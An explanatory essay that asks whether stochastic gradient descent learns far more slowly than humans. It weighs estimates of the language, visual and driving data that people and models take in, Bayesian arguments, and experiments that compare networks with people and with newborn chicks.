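# Does SGD learn orders of magnitude more slowly than humans? Sample efficiency and the evidence that SGD approximates Bayesian inference

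## What the claim says and why Bayesian learning seems to contradict it

Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and developers train them on far more text, driving or game play than anyone encounters in a lifetime. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the network's error. Many people conclude from the quantity of data that SGD learns orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more slowly than the brain. Other research seems to contradict this conclusion, because it finds that SGD behaves roughly like Bayesian inference, the textbook ideal of learning from evidence.

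Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made a bold version of the slowness claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He argues that people are "thousands to millions of times" more sample efficient than current models. The high end comes from language, where he estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words or word-pieces by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. The comparison for driving is near the low end. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and even when Patel includes sixteen years of earlier physical experience, he puts the total at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed.

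This argument is common. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, uses it against the prospect of human-level AI, pointing out that the writer's four-month-old will learn to speak without first flooding Wikipedia with requests. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) opens by calling the argument a "pet peeve".

In a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche took the other side, arguing that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. He says that people who learn to drive in thirty hours have already had about two decades of pretraining (the long initial phase of learning from broad data, before a model adapts to particular tasks). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that the driving comparison is unfair but replies that no known general algorithm could take eighteen years of varied experience and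 then learn to drive in thirty hours. Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, accepts that people learn from far less data but finds that networks do about as well as people in like-for-like tests, and calls this an "apparent contradiction".

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Patel defines sample efficiency as how much data a learner needs in a domain to become competent there, but his language figure compares everything a person has heard or read with everything in a model's training data. A learner can do poorly on total data since birth and still need little data for one more skill, or the reverse. Patel thinks that models do poorly on both measures. He says that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not.

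### How SGD and Bayesian inference learn

A network starts with random parameters. SGD draws a small batch of training examples, computes the loss on them (the number that training lowers), works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss, and moves each one slightly the helpful way. In symbols:

new θ = old θ − η × g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient (the slope of the loss on that batch) and η for the learning rate. SGD then repeats the update on the next batch. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. A language model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its loss is the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

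Learning speed is how much performance improves per example or per hour of experience, and the claim that SGD is slow concerns improvement per example. The learning rate is a different quantity, the step size that the experimenter sets. A higher learning rate can make a network improve faster, improve more slowly, or stop improving at all.

Bayesian inference starts from a set of possible rules and a prior, the probability that the learner gives to each rule before it sees the data. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the probabilities after the data:

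P(rule | data) = P(rule) × P(data | rule) / P(data)

Bayes' theorem raises the probability of rules that made the data likely and lowers the probability of the others. The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all the rules, weighting each by its rule's posterior probability. The theorem does not specify the prior.

A network with random parameters is far more likely to compute some functions than others, and this distribution over functions can serve as a prior. Researchers also speak, more loosely, of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. For example, an older type of image network slides a small window across the picture, which protects it from errors when an object shifts by a few pixels. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives an extreme example.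 Suppose that a network's random starting values happened, by chance, to equal those of a fully trained one. It would have all the trained network's knowledge before seeing any examples, and all of that knowledge would count as inductive bias.

### The contradiction

Put as an argument, the puzzle has three premises:

1. SGD approximates Bayesian inference.
2. Bayesian inference wastes no data, so no learner can do better from the same examples.
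3. People reach the performance of SGD-trained networks with thousands of times less data.

If SGD is nearly Bayesian, and no learning method is more sample-efficient than Bayesian inference, then the brain should not be a thousand times more sample-efficient than SGD. If it is, either one of those premises is false or the argument needs an unstated assumption.

The link between SGD and Bayesian inference has respectable support. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) showed that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate Bayesian inference with suitable settings. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the functions that SGD finds with those that a Bayesian posterior favours, and concluded that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler. In *Almost Bayesian* (2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker argued that if SGD settles late in training, it settles into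 a modified form of the posterior.

None of these results shows that SGD needs as little data as exact Bayesian inference would. Approximating Bayesian inference is easily confused with matching its data efficiency, as the discussion under *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* shows. One commenter claimed that SGD differs from full Bayesian inference only by corrections that quickly stop being worth the extra computation. Another objected that SGD's good performance against rival methods is no evidence that it is close to the ideal. The first commenter then distinguished inference per unit of data from inference per unit of computation, and granted that a shortage of data, which is the case at issue here, "changes things".

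The premise that Bayesian inference wastes no data is a theorem with a condition. Let M(x) be the probability that the learner gives to a whole run of data x, averaged over all rules according to its prior. If nature really does draw the true rule from that prior, then x occurs with probability M(x), and a forecaster who uses any other probabilities Q(x) suffers an extra surprise that averages

Σ M(x) × log₂ [M(x) / Q(x)]

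which is never negative. So nobody beats the Bayesian learner on average over its own prior. For one particular rule the guarantee is weaker. M(x) is at least P(rule) × P(x | rule), so the learner's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew the rule from the start by at most log₂ [1 / P(rule)] bits. With a high prior on the truth that is a small price. With a tiny prior it can be enormous, and the learner has still made no mistake in its reasoning.

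### What the argument leaves unstated

The three premises lead to a contradiction only if we also assume that people and networks start from the same prior, see the same data and face the same task, and that a guarantee that holds on average over the learner's own prior carries over to real-world problems. A toy case shows how much the contradiction depends on each of these assumptions.

Line up 1,000 objects by size and let a hidden rule label each of them yes or no. There are 2^1000 possible rules, one for every way of labelling the line. A learner that believes equally in all of them needs 1,000 yes/no answers, because each answer halves the number of surviving rules and carries no information about any other object. After 999 labels the last is still a coin toss. (*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* has a homely version: told that the first of three siblings is male and the second female,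 the most brilliant reasoner conceivable cannot deduce the sex of the third.)

A second learner expects a cut-off, with every object above some size labelled yes and every object below it labelled no. There are 1,001 such rules, and the learner gives each a probability of 2^-10 and spreads the small remainder over all other rules. If the true rule is a cut-off, the learner can ask about the middle object, then about the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Each answer roughly doubles the probability of the true rule, so ten answers raise it from 2^-10 to nearly 1. Both learners apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the first needs about a hundred times as many answers.

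| Learner's prior | Labels it sees | Goal | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal belief in all 2^1000 rules | Any | Find the exact rule | 1,000 |
| 2^-10 on each cut-off rule | Its own choice | Find the exact rule | About 10 |
| 2^-10 on each cut-off rule | Random objects | Find the exact rule | About 670 |
| 2^-10 on each cut-off rule | Random objects | Label 99% of objects correctly, on average | About 50 |

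The lower rows keep the prior fixed and change only the data or the goal. When the objects are chosen at random, the learner can't be sure of the exact cut-off until it has seen the two objects on either side of it, which on average takes about two thirds of the objects on the line. If it only has to label nearly all the objects correctly, about 50 random examples are enough. The same learner with the same prior therefore needs 10, 50 or 670 examples, depending on choices that an experimenter might not think to report.

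The cut-off learner is not better in general, either. If the label of each object had been set by a coin toss, the cut-off learner would almost certainly have needed to see nearly all the labels too. It would also have made some confident mistakes first, so the even-handed learner would have done slightly better. Each learner is the best possible in the world that its prior describes, so calling one more efficient without qualification makes a claim about the world as well as the learner.

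The comparison between people and networks fits none of these assumptions well. A newborn brain and a randomly initialised network surely do not have the same prior. Children see and touch as well as listen, and they can ask questions. Branwen points out that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to be better than people at predicting the next token, and that no living person could match the breadth of questions on which developers test language models. People do better than those models on other tasks. So the meaning of "the same performance" in the premise about people depends on the test.

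### Four possible explanations

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed the explanations he had heard for the gap. People may have bigger networks, a childhood and education that serve as pretraining, built-in instincts, a special brain architecture, or a better learning algorithm. For the argument about Bayes, these explanations fall under four possibilities. Several can be true at once, and their effects may multiply. A hundredfold difference from one source and a tenfold difference from another would then make a thousandfold gap.

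People may simply have better priors for the things people do. Evolution is the obvious source, but Patel objects that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of parameters in a leading model. (The genome is nearer 750 megabytes at two bits per base pair, which strengthens his argument.) This is a good argument against the idea that evolution stored a trained network, but a weaker one against evolution as a source of priors, because a good prior can be very short. "Expect a cut-off" is three words long and makes 990 of 1,000 answers unnecessary. Patel himself suggests that evolution may have found the right loss functions and training settings, which would be inductive biases in the sense used here. Experience supplies priors as well, so an adult who meets a new video game brings a lifetime of them. If priors explain the gap, it should narrow when an experimenter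 takes away people's prior knowledge or gives a network something equivalent.

A second possibility is that people and networks have had different data or taken different tests. The usual explanation is sensory data, since a word count leaves out everything a child sees. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf grow up with the same general intelligence, and Branwen that most sensory input is too repetitive to teach much. Branwen also doubts that the data children choose for themselves helps much, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times. These replies suggest that the quantity of sensory data isn't the whole explanation, but they don't settle how much a few well-timed examples can help. In the toy case, such examples alone reduced the number of labels needed from 670 to 10. A direct test would give people, or animals, and networks the same examples and the same test.

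Developers of large models have mostly used compute-optimal training, which means choosing the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. When fresh text is cheap, they have little reason to use less of it, so the number of training tokens reflects their compute budget as much as a limit of SGD. Larger models do learn more from each example, but Patel doubts that size can help enough. His argument rests on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It gives the loss as a constant plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with the amount of data. At the compute-optimal point, the two terms are of similar size. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term almost twice as large, which takes about a tenth of the data. If the formula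 holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to, size alone cannot explain a gap of a factor of thousands. The formula doesn't cover what developers could gain by changing the training recipe, for instance by training on the same text for many epochs with safeguards against memorisation.

Finally, SGD may need more examples than an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior, even if it tends to settle on similar functions, because its small gradient steps may fail to find a rule that the data are already sufficient to identify. Of the four possibilities, only this one counts against SGD as a learning method, rather than against the knowledge it starts with or how developers use it. Comparisons with people cannot isolate it, because people also differ from networks in the other three respects. Isolating it requires comparing SGD with Bayesian inference on the same network, with the same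 prior and the same examples.

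## How much data people and networks take in

The data counts behind the claim that SGD is slow are most reliable for language, because words are easy to define and some developers disclose how much text they used. Counts for vision, driving and games depend much more on the choices of the person counting.

### Words and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, so his rate gives 210 million words. That is 280 million tokens rather than the 200 million he states, but the difference hardly matters here.

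His rate is high for a small child. In one study, 329 American families put a recorder in the clothing of a child between two months and four years old. Once children were past their first few months, the recorders picked up an average of about 12,600 adult words in a twelve-hour day, or 1,050 an hour. At that pace a child would hear 4.6 million words a year and 55 million by age 12. This total leaves out speech from other children and television, and anything the child later reads.

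The often-quoted figure of 100 million words by age 12 or 13 comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) limited the competition's two main tracks to 10 million and 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives the estimate behind the larger limit as 24 to 84 million words by age 12, or 2 to 7 million a year. The organisers rounded up, so 100 million is closer to an upper bound than an average.

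Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimates wider bounds in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He takes a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech around a child and adds two or three books a week for a keen reader, for a total of about 400 million words by age 20. A child in a home with little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by the same age.

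*The Richness of Experience*, a recent preprint by Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a direct measurement. They put cameras and microphones in family homes, recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of each child's first 1,000 days, and used software to transcribe the speech near the child. The eight children analysed so far heard between 6 and 27 million words each. If both of those totals cover the median of 960 days, that is 2.3 to 10 million words a year, or 27 to 123 million by age 12. A hundred million words by age 12 is therefore realistic for a talkative household but three or four times too high for a quiet one.

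Knoche lists the training data totals that developers of open models have disclosed: about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Many companies keep their totals secret, so Patel's "100s of trillions" for the leading models is an estimate. The table converts words to tokens and shows how many times larger the disclosed totals are than what a person takes in.

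| Person | Words so far | Ratio for 15 trillion tokens | Ratio for 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 12, low BabyLM estimate | 24 million | 470,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Age 12, high BabyLM estimate | 84 million | 130,000 | 360,000 |
| Age 18, Patel's rate | 210 million | 54,000 | 140,000 |
| Age 20, Frank's lower bound | 30 million | 380,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Age 20, Frank's upper bound | 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 |

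By all of these counts, networks take in more language than people do, by about four and a half to six orders of magnitude. Patel's "close to a million fold" is right only if the corpus has about 200 trillion tokens, which is in the upper part of his range. Knoche understates the gap when he puts a 12-year-old's 100 million words "roughly four orders of magnitude" below a frontier corpus. The corpora he lists are 110,000 to 300,000 times larger than that, or about five orders of magnitude.

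Frank's 2023 estimate of a gap of three to five orders of magnitude comes from comparing people with GPT-3, at 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, at about a trillion. Qwen 3's corpus is 72 times the size of GPT-3's. The ratio of network to human data rose because developers' budgets grew, not because SGD became less efficient.

Headlines about the gap have the same problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That figure is consistent with a corpus of GPT-3's size and a child who hears about 5.4 million words a year. Dividing Qwen 3's corpus by the same number of words per year gives 6.6 million years.

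### What reaches the eye

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, has tried to put a number on the sensory data that word counts omit. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out LeCun's original sum, which goes as follows:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, so two eyes deliver 20 megabytes a second.
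3. Over four years that makes about 1,150 terabytes.
4. A large language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes.

The child comes out 57 times ahead, which LeCun rounds to 50. (The version that Le gives also multiplies the text by 0.75 words per token. That step has no place in a count of bytes, though it only moves the ratio to 77.)

LeCun has since used a much lower figure for the eye. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second", a twentieth of his original rate, and a large model's training data at 100 terabytes. At that rate, four years of vision come to 58 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* also reports his claim that the child has taken in about as much data as the internet's text contains.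 He originally estimated that the child had taken in fifty times as much, but he still concludes that text alone is too poor a source.

Knoche reaches a similar rate using better-documented evidence. He relies on Koch and colleagues (2006), who recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina with a million output cells would send about 10 megabits a second. That is 10 *bits* per fibre per second, whereas LeCun had assumed 10 bytes. Knoche adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene, which gives 12 megabits a second. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by age 12, so the total is about 300 terabytes.

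The ratio of visual input to training text depends on how one measures the text. Forty trillion tokens stored at 16 bits each take up 80 terabytes, and the 12-year-old's visual input is about 4 times that. But text is predictable, and Knoche estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of information after good compression. On that basis, the visual input is 15 times as large as the text. The second ratio is less fair because it removes the redundancy from the text but leaves most of it in the visual input. The estimate from guinea pigs treats the fibres as roughly independent, though neighbouring fibres respond to neighbouring parts of the same scene, and it ignores how much one minute looks like the next. Knoche acknowledges the longer-term redundancy but doesn't try to subtract it.

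*Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts data at the eye's 130 million light receptors rather than at the optic nerve. It assumes that each receptor fires ten times a second and arrives at 153 petabytes by age 30. The retina condenses that signal about a hundredfold before it leaves the eye. At the other extreme, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour amounts to about 10 bits per second. The next table applies each rate to the same 200 million waking seconds.

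| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Ratio to 80 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light receptors | 1.3 billion | 32,500 terabytes | 400 |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's original rate | 160 million | 4,000 terabytes | 50 |
| Optic nerve, Knoche's correction | 12 million | 300 terabytes | 4 |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's later rate | 8 million | 200 terabytes | 2.5 |
| Behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 | 250 megabytes | 0.000003 |

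The behavioural figure measures output, so it can't be used to estimate how much data a child learns from. But it suggests that people act on a tiny fraction of what reaches the eye, so whether raw bits are the right thing to count seems more important than which of the upper rows to use.

### Redundancy, blindness and pictures

Branwen calls the raw sensory bitrate "meaningless" because the input is so repetitive. He says that when people try to measure the information in images, video or sound, they usually get the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. He adds that in text-to-image models, the part that processes the text is often far larger than the part that generates the image.

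LeCun's answer, in Le's summary, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a network can't predict one part of its input from another if the parts are unrelated. Both sides have a point, but at different stages of learning. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the posterior only if the rules still under consideration gave it different probabilities. An infant who doesn't yet know that objects persist can learn it from seeing a cup stay put, so early redundancy is informative, but the ten-thousandth sight of the cup leaves every rule about as probable as before. The amount of data that matters for learning is therefore much smaller than the retina's output, though I know of no way to tell from these estimates how much smaller.

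Patel includes sensory input, which he puts at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood, but he doesn't show how he calculated this. One new picture every waking second, at 250 tokens a picture, would produce about 100 billion tokens by age 18. Knoche's 300 terabytes, at 16 bits a token, would be 150 trillion tokens by age 12. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is 400 times larger than the 100 billion total but smaller than the 150 trillion one. Much of the dispute over the size of the gap therefore depends on how many tokens a second of sight is worth.

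Comparing people with and without a given sense avoids that question. Byrnes says, from memory, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data going to the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet he says people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If his percentages are right, a blind child takes in about 3 terabytes by age 12 instead of 300. The ratio of the child's data to the text corpus then falls from 4 to about 1/25, with no comparable fall in intelligence.

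Knoche guesses, however, that hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position might together double the visual total. In that case a blind child would still receive 300 terabytes, and the argument would be much weaker. Neither man gives a measurement of the data from the other senses.

Patel claims, without citing a study, that blind and deaf people have normal general intelligence. Branwen makes the narrower claim that they do much worse at language tasks, while their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. But signing is language too, and a child of fluent signers may see a lot of it.

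Even so, the argument is a serious problem for the claim that the eye's bandwidth explains the whole gap. Sensory experience could still be important. A blind child learns by touch that objects are solid and stay where they are, so the senses may largely duplicate one another, and losing one would then make little difference.

Byrnes also objects that models are trained on images as well as text, so a fair comparison with a sighted child would count both. He guesses that the images would add a lot of data. A billion photographs of 100 kilobytes each would be enough to change the ratio, since they come to 100 terabytes, more than all the text in the comparison.

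### What counts as one sample

Human experience can also be counted in units other than bits and tokens, and the choice of unit alone changes how far a person's data falls short of what a comparable network would need. In a 2021 exchange on LessWrong, one participant counted in seconds, reasoning that the brain evaluates and adjusts its connections on about that timescale. A lifetime then supplies about 10^9 data points, ten thousand times fewer than scaling laws suggested for a network the size of the brain. Another participant thought that people observe and react about ten times faster, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of a thousand. Counting in days would raise it to roughly a billion.

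The network's total depends just as much on what is counted. Suppose a developer trains a network on 40 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million. SGD then updates the parameters 4 million times. If the brain made one update a second, it would make that many in about seven weeks, so counting updates would make the network look like the faster learner.

Another measure is how much a learner retains. The Swaddle's *Kids' Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* reports an estimate by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and his colleagues that a person has to learn about 1.5 megabytes to master a native language by age 18. That is about one bit for every 17 of the 210 million words at Patel's rate. By this measure, people either discard nearly all the language they encounter or already know the information in it.

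### Driving and StarCraft

Knoche gives about 200 million miles of driving for Waymo's driverless cars on public roads and 10 billion for Tesla's customers with the company's supervised self-driving software switched on. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million and 330 million hours, or about 330,000 and 17 million times a teenager's 20 hours of practice.

Counting sixteen years of waking life gives the teenager about 93,000 hours and lowers the factors to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel's "at least" three to four orders of magnitude therefore fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's on real roads. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds about 360 times the teenager's waking hours, so Waymo's ratio is large again if simulated driving counts.

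Fleet mileage is a poor measure of training data. The cars keep adding miles after the software can drive, so a company looks less efficient as its service grows. The totals also don't show how many of those miles engineers used for training. Finally, Waymo's software has to drive well enough to run a taxi service, whereas a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a novice.

Knoche suspects that the size of the onboard computer matters most. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, room for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, though nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger network could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied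 driving, using an existing training method. Two years of continuous driving is nearly 900 times a teenager's practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life, so even if this hopeful guess is right, whether the network needed more data than the teenager would depend on which of the two is counted.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 games between people, or 18.5 years of play at ten minutes a game. Knoche calculates that it then played against versions of itself for about 13,300 game-years, a total that DeepMind's paper doesn't report. He derives it from 12 learners, each receiving 25,000 new steps a second for 44 days, with 0.369 seconds of game time per step. That is about 1,100 years per learner. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so the program's disadvantage is large whether one counts the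 whole group or a single learner, but its size differs twelvefold between the two.

Many efficient game-playing systems learn a model of the game and then train on imagined play. Byrnes argues that imagined practice should still count when comparing how much experience people and networks need. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the other 40 million, he would still want to know about the 40 million. He points out that a person replaying a memory is mostly not attending to anything else, so the replay uses time that could have gone to new experience. But for an engineer with little data and plenty of computing power, only the 100 real games are scarce.

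### Why a ratio of inputs is not enough

All these ratios divide one learner's input by another's without checking that the two learned the same things. A network trained on 40 trillion tokens also learns programming, law, medicine and dozens of other languages from that text, while a person also learns skills other than language, such as how to cook and cross a road. Dividing the 40 trillion tokens by the 12 million bits in Piantadosi's estimate therefore doesn't show that a network needs 3 million tokens to learn one bit of language.

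A participant in the 2021 exchange sensibly proposed that the tasks compared should match the data counted. Someone who counts only the language a person has taken in should compare people and networks on language tasks, while someone who counts everything the person has seen and touched should also compare them on walking, handling objects and other skills. The participant thought people would do better in both comparisons. The reply was that nobody had yet trained a network the size of a brain on as much data, or as varied data, as a person gets, so the second comparison remained open.

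Frank also suggests that part of the apparent gap may come from the testing, because researchers often give language models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a good deal of help. He doubts that better tests would close the gap, since adults pass most of the tests that developers set for language models despite having taken in far less language. He also notes that children who hear a tenth as much language as others can still learn the rules of a new board game. A count of the words a child has heard therefore doesn't measure how many the child needed.

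The same is true of a network's training corpus. If a network matched a 12-year-old on some agreed test after one trillion tokens, the ratio for that test would be about 7,500, even if the developer went on to train it on trillions more.

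## People, animals and networks trained on the same task

An experimenter can compare a network with a person or animal by giving both the same examples and then the same test, rather than by dividing one's lifetime input by the other's. The tasks have to be small, since nobody can read 40 trillion tokens. The best experiments use pictures of made-up objects, a single object seen from new angles, and old video games. In several of them, networks do about as well as people or animals, though the learners start with different knowledge and abilities.

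### Sorting unfamiliar objects

In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught people and networks to sort objects into three invented families (Lauz, Puns and Eulf). Their software generated the objects by imitating how embryos develop. Members of a family look alike because they descend from the same parent shape, but no simple rule defines the family.

The training set had 36 images, showing six objects from each family at two angles. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, chose one of the three names and then learned whether they were right. After each pass through the set, they classified 51 new images without feedback. Six passes made 216 training trials. Six networks were trained on the same images and labels with Adam, a variant of SGD, which updated their parameters after every four images, or 54 times in all. The experimenters didn't add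 the usual flipped and cropped copies of the images, because people didn't see any.

Guessing would give 33% correct. The table shows the results for people after the last pass and for networks at their best pass. The lag is the gap between accuracy on the training images and on new ones, averaged over the passes in which the learner was still improving.

| Learner | Training images correct | New images correct | Lag in percentage points |
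|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 79% | 75% | 0.2 |
| 3 older networks | 92% | 75% | 11 to 23 |
| 3 newer networks | 96% | 83% | 5 to 26 |

The networks therefore gained at least as much accuracy per training image as people did. With only seven people, the human average is uncertain by at least four or five points either way, so the newer networks' lead is less certain than it looks. Twelve people took part, but Huber and colleagues excluded one who started above chance and four who showed no clear learning. Including those four would have lowered the human score. The researchers also picked each network's best pass by its accuracy on the test images, which favored the networks.

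The main difference between people and the networks was a lag in generalisation. People could apply what they learned from the training images to new ones straight away, while the networks improved first on the training images and only later on new ones. The lag was no smaller in networks that were larger or better at recognising ordinary photographs. Huber and colleagues conclude that people form general categories from the start, whereas networks first learn details specific to the training set.

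The lag is a real difference in how people and networks learn, but it isn't a difference in sample efficiency. The newer networks got more new images right than people did, and they still had a lag because they got even more of the training images right. A person with an excellent memory for 36 pictures would also show a lag. It is a problem only when memorising the training images makes a network worse on new ones, as happened to some of the networks after the fourth or fifth pass.

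The bigger qualification is that all six networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Huber and colleagues wanted this as a rough substitute for an adult's visual experience. They replaced only each network's output layer, so SGD could link three new names to shapes and textures that the network could already detect. The result therefore shows how fast SGD adapts a pretrained network. A network with random parameters would almost certainly have learned much less from 54 updates, though the experiment didn't include one.

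Even pretrained networks don't always learn as well as people. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in which adults learned to tell pairs of unfamiliar objects apart. The networks had a fixed visual stage and could change only how they used its output. Some predicted the course of human learning fairly well, but they generalised less well than people after one or a few examples. This is compatible with Huber and colleagues' own result if people's advantage is greatest at the beginning, since learners in the newer experiment had seen 36 labelled images by the end of the first pass.

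### Chicks raised with one object

Adults always have prior experience, so testing newborns gives a cleaner comparison. Chicks are suitable because they can walk on their first day and will imprint on, or become attached to, almost any object they see early on. In a 2013 experiment, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and moved each one to a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape on one of the screens, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees.

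In the second week, one screen showed that shape from one of twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar shape. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar shape. The task was harder because, on most trials, the unfamiliar shape matched the chick's earlier view more closely, pixel by pixel, than the familiar shape did. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new ones, where chance was 50%.

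Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. They moved a virtual camera around it and recorded 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Developers usually think these networks need especially large amounts of data, because they have few built-in assumptions about space.

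SGD trained each network without labels, adjusting it so that images from the same 300 milliseconds produced similar internal descriptions and images from other times produced different ones. To test what each network had learned, the experimenters froze it and trained a simple classifier to use its descriptions to tell the two objects apart. The classifier saw labelled images of both objects from eleven ranges of angles and had to recognise the objects from the twelfth. All but the smallest transformers clearly reached the chicks' level, and they also matched the chicks when the classifier had labelled images from only one range of angles.

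Convolutional networks, an older design that processes an image through a sliding window, scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the transformers. Lee and colleagues had already found that such networks could match the chicks after training on 10,000 images.

### How many images does a chick see?

These experiments give the chicks and the networks the same surroundings but not the same number of images, since nobody knows how to count images for a chick. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) make a rough estimate in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, based on the idea that the brain learns in cycles of a tenth of a second. A chick that slept half the time would take in about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in its first week. By that measure, the network's 80,000 images amount to 2.2 waking hours.

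However, SGD went through those images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The network therefore had nearly three times as much visual experience as the chick if repeated images count, and a thirty-eighth as much if they don't.

The 2024 experiments also don't show whether the chicks or the networks could have learned from less data. The best convolutional network's accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 images, or 33 minutes of looking at ten images a second. The chicks took their test only after a week, so their score would be the same whether they had learned the object in the first ten minutes or needed several days. The experiments do show that the chamber contained enough data for both.

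Unlike the chicks, the classifier was also given labels and shown the second object before the test. To address this, Pandey and colleagues tested a version without labels. They trained an add-on to reconstruct images of the one familiar object from the frozen network's descriptions, then measured its error on each test image. A larger error means the image is less like the training images. Errors were higher for the unfamiliar object in the convolutional network and in three of four transformers.

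The differences were statistically clear but small. If the convolutional network's errors are roughly normally distributed, the reported statistics imply that a random image of the familiar object would have a lower error than a random image of the other object about 57% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the chicks' 69%, because a chick had 20 minutes per trial to choose. But the label-free result is weaker than the scores with a trained classifier suggest.

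Another of the 2024 experiments raises a similar doubt. Pandey and colleagues trained some networks on the same number of images as before, but taken from cameras that adults wore during everyday activities. These networks had never seen either object in training, yet they generally did about as well on the test. A chick has to remember one particular object, whereas a network with a labelled classifier needs only a good general way to describe shapes, which it could apparently learn from video of a white room or of everyday activities.

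### What the chick brings from the egg

Rebuilding the chamber for the network removes most of the difference between what it sees and what a chick sees after hatching, but the two still start out different. A chick inherits a visual system that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and spontaneous waves of activity in its retina may train that system before it hatches. The network starts with random parameters in an architecture that engineers chose.

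The architecture of convolutional networks contributes a lot even before training, partly because engineers modelled it on the animal visual system. Pandey and colleagues measured this contribution by attaching the classifier to untrained networks. A 10-layer network scored 60.1%, and a 34-layer one scored 76.1%, which was better than the chicks did on new views. Training the larger network with one of the learning methods added only 4.2 points, so its success mostly reflects its architecture and the classifier.

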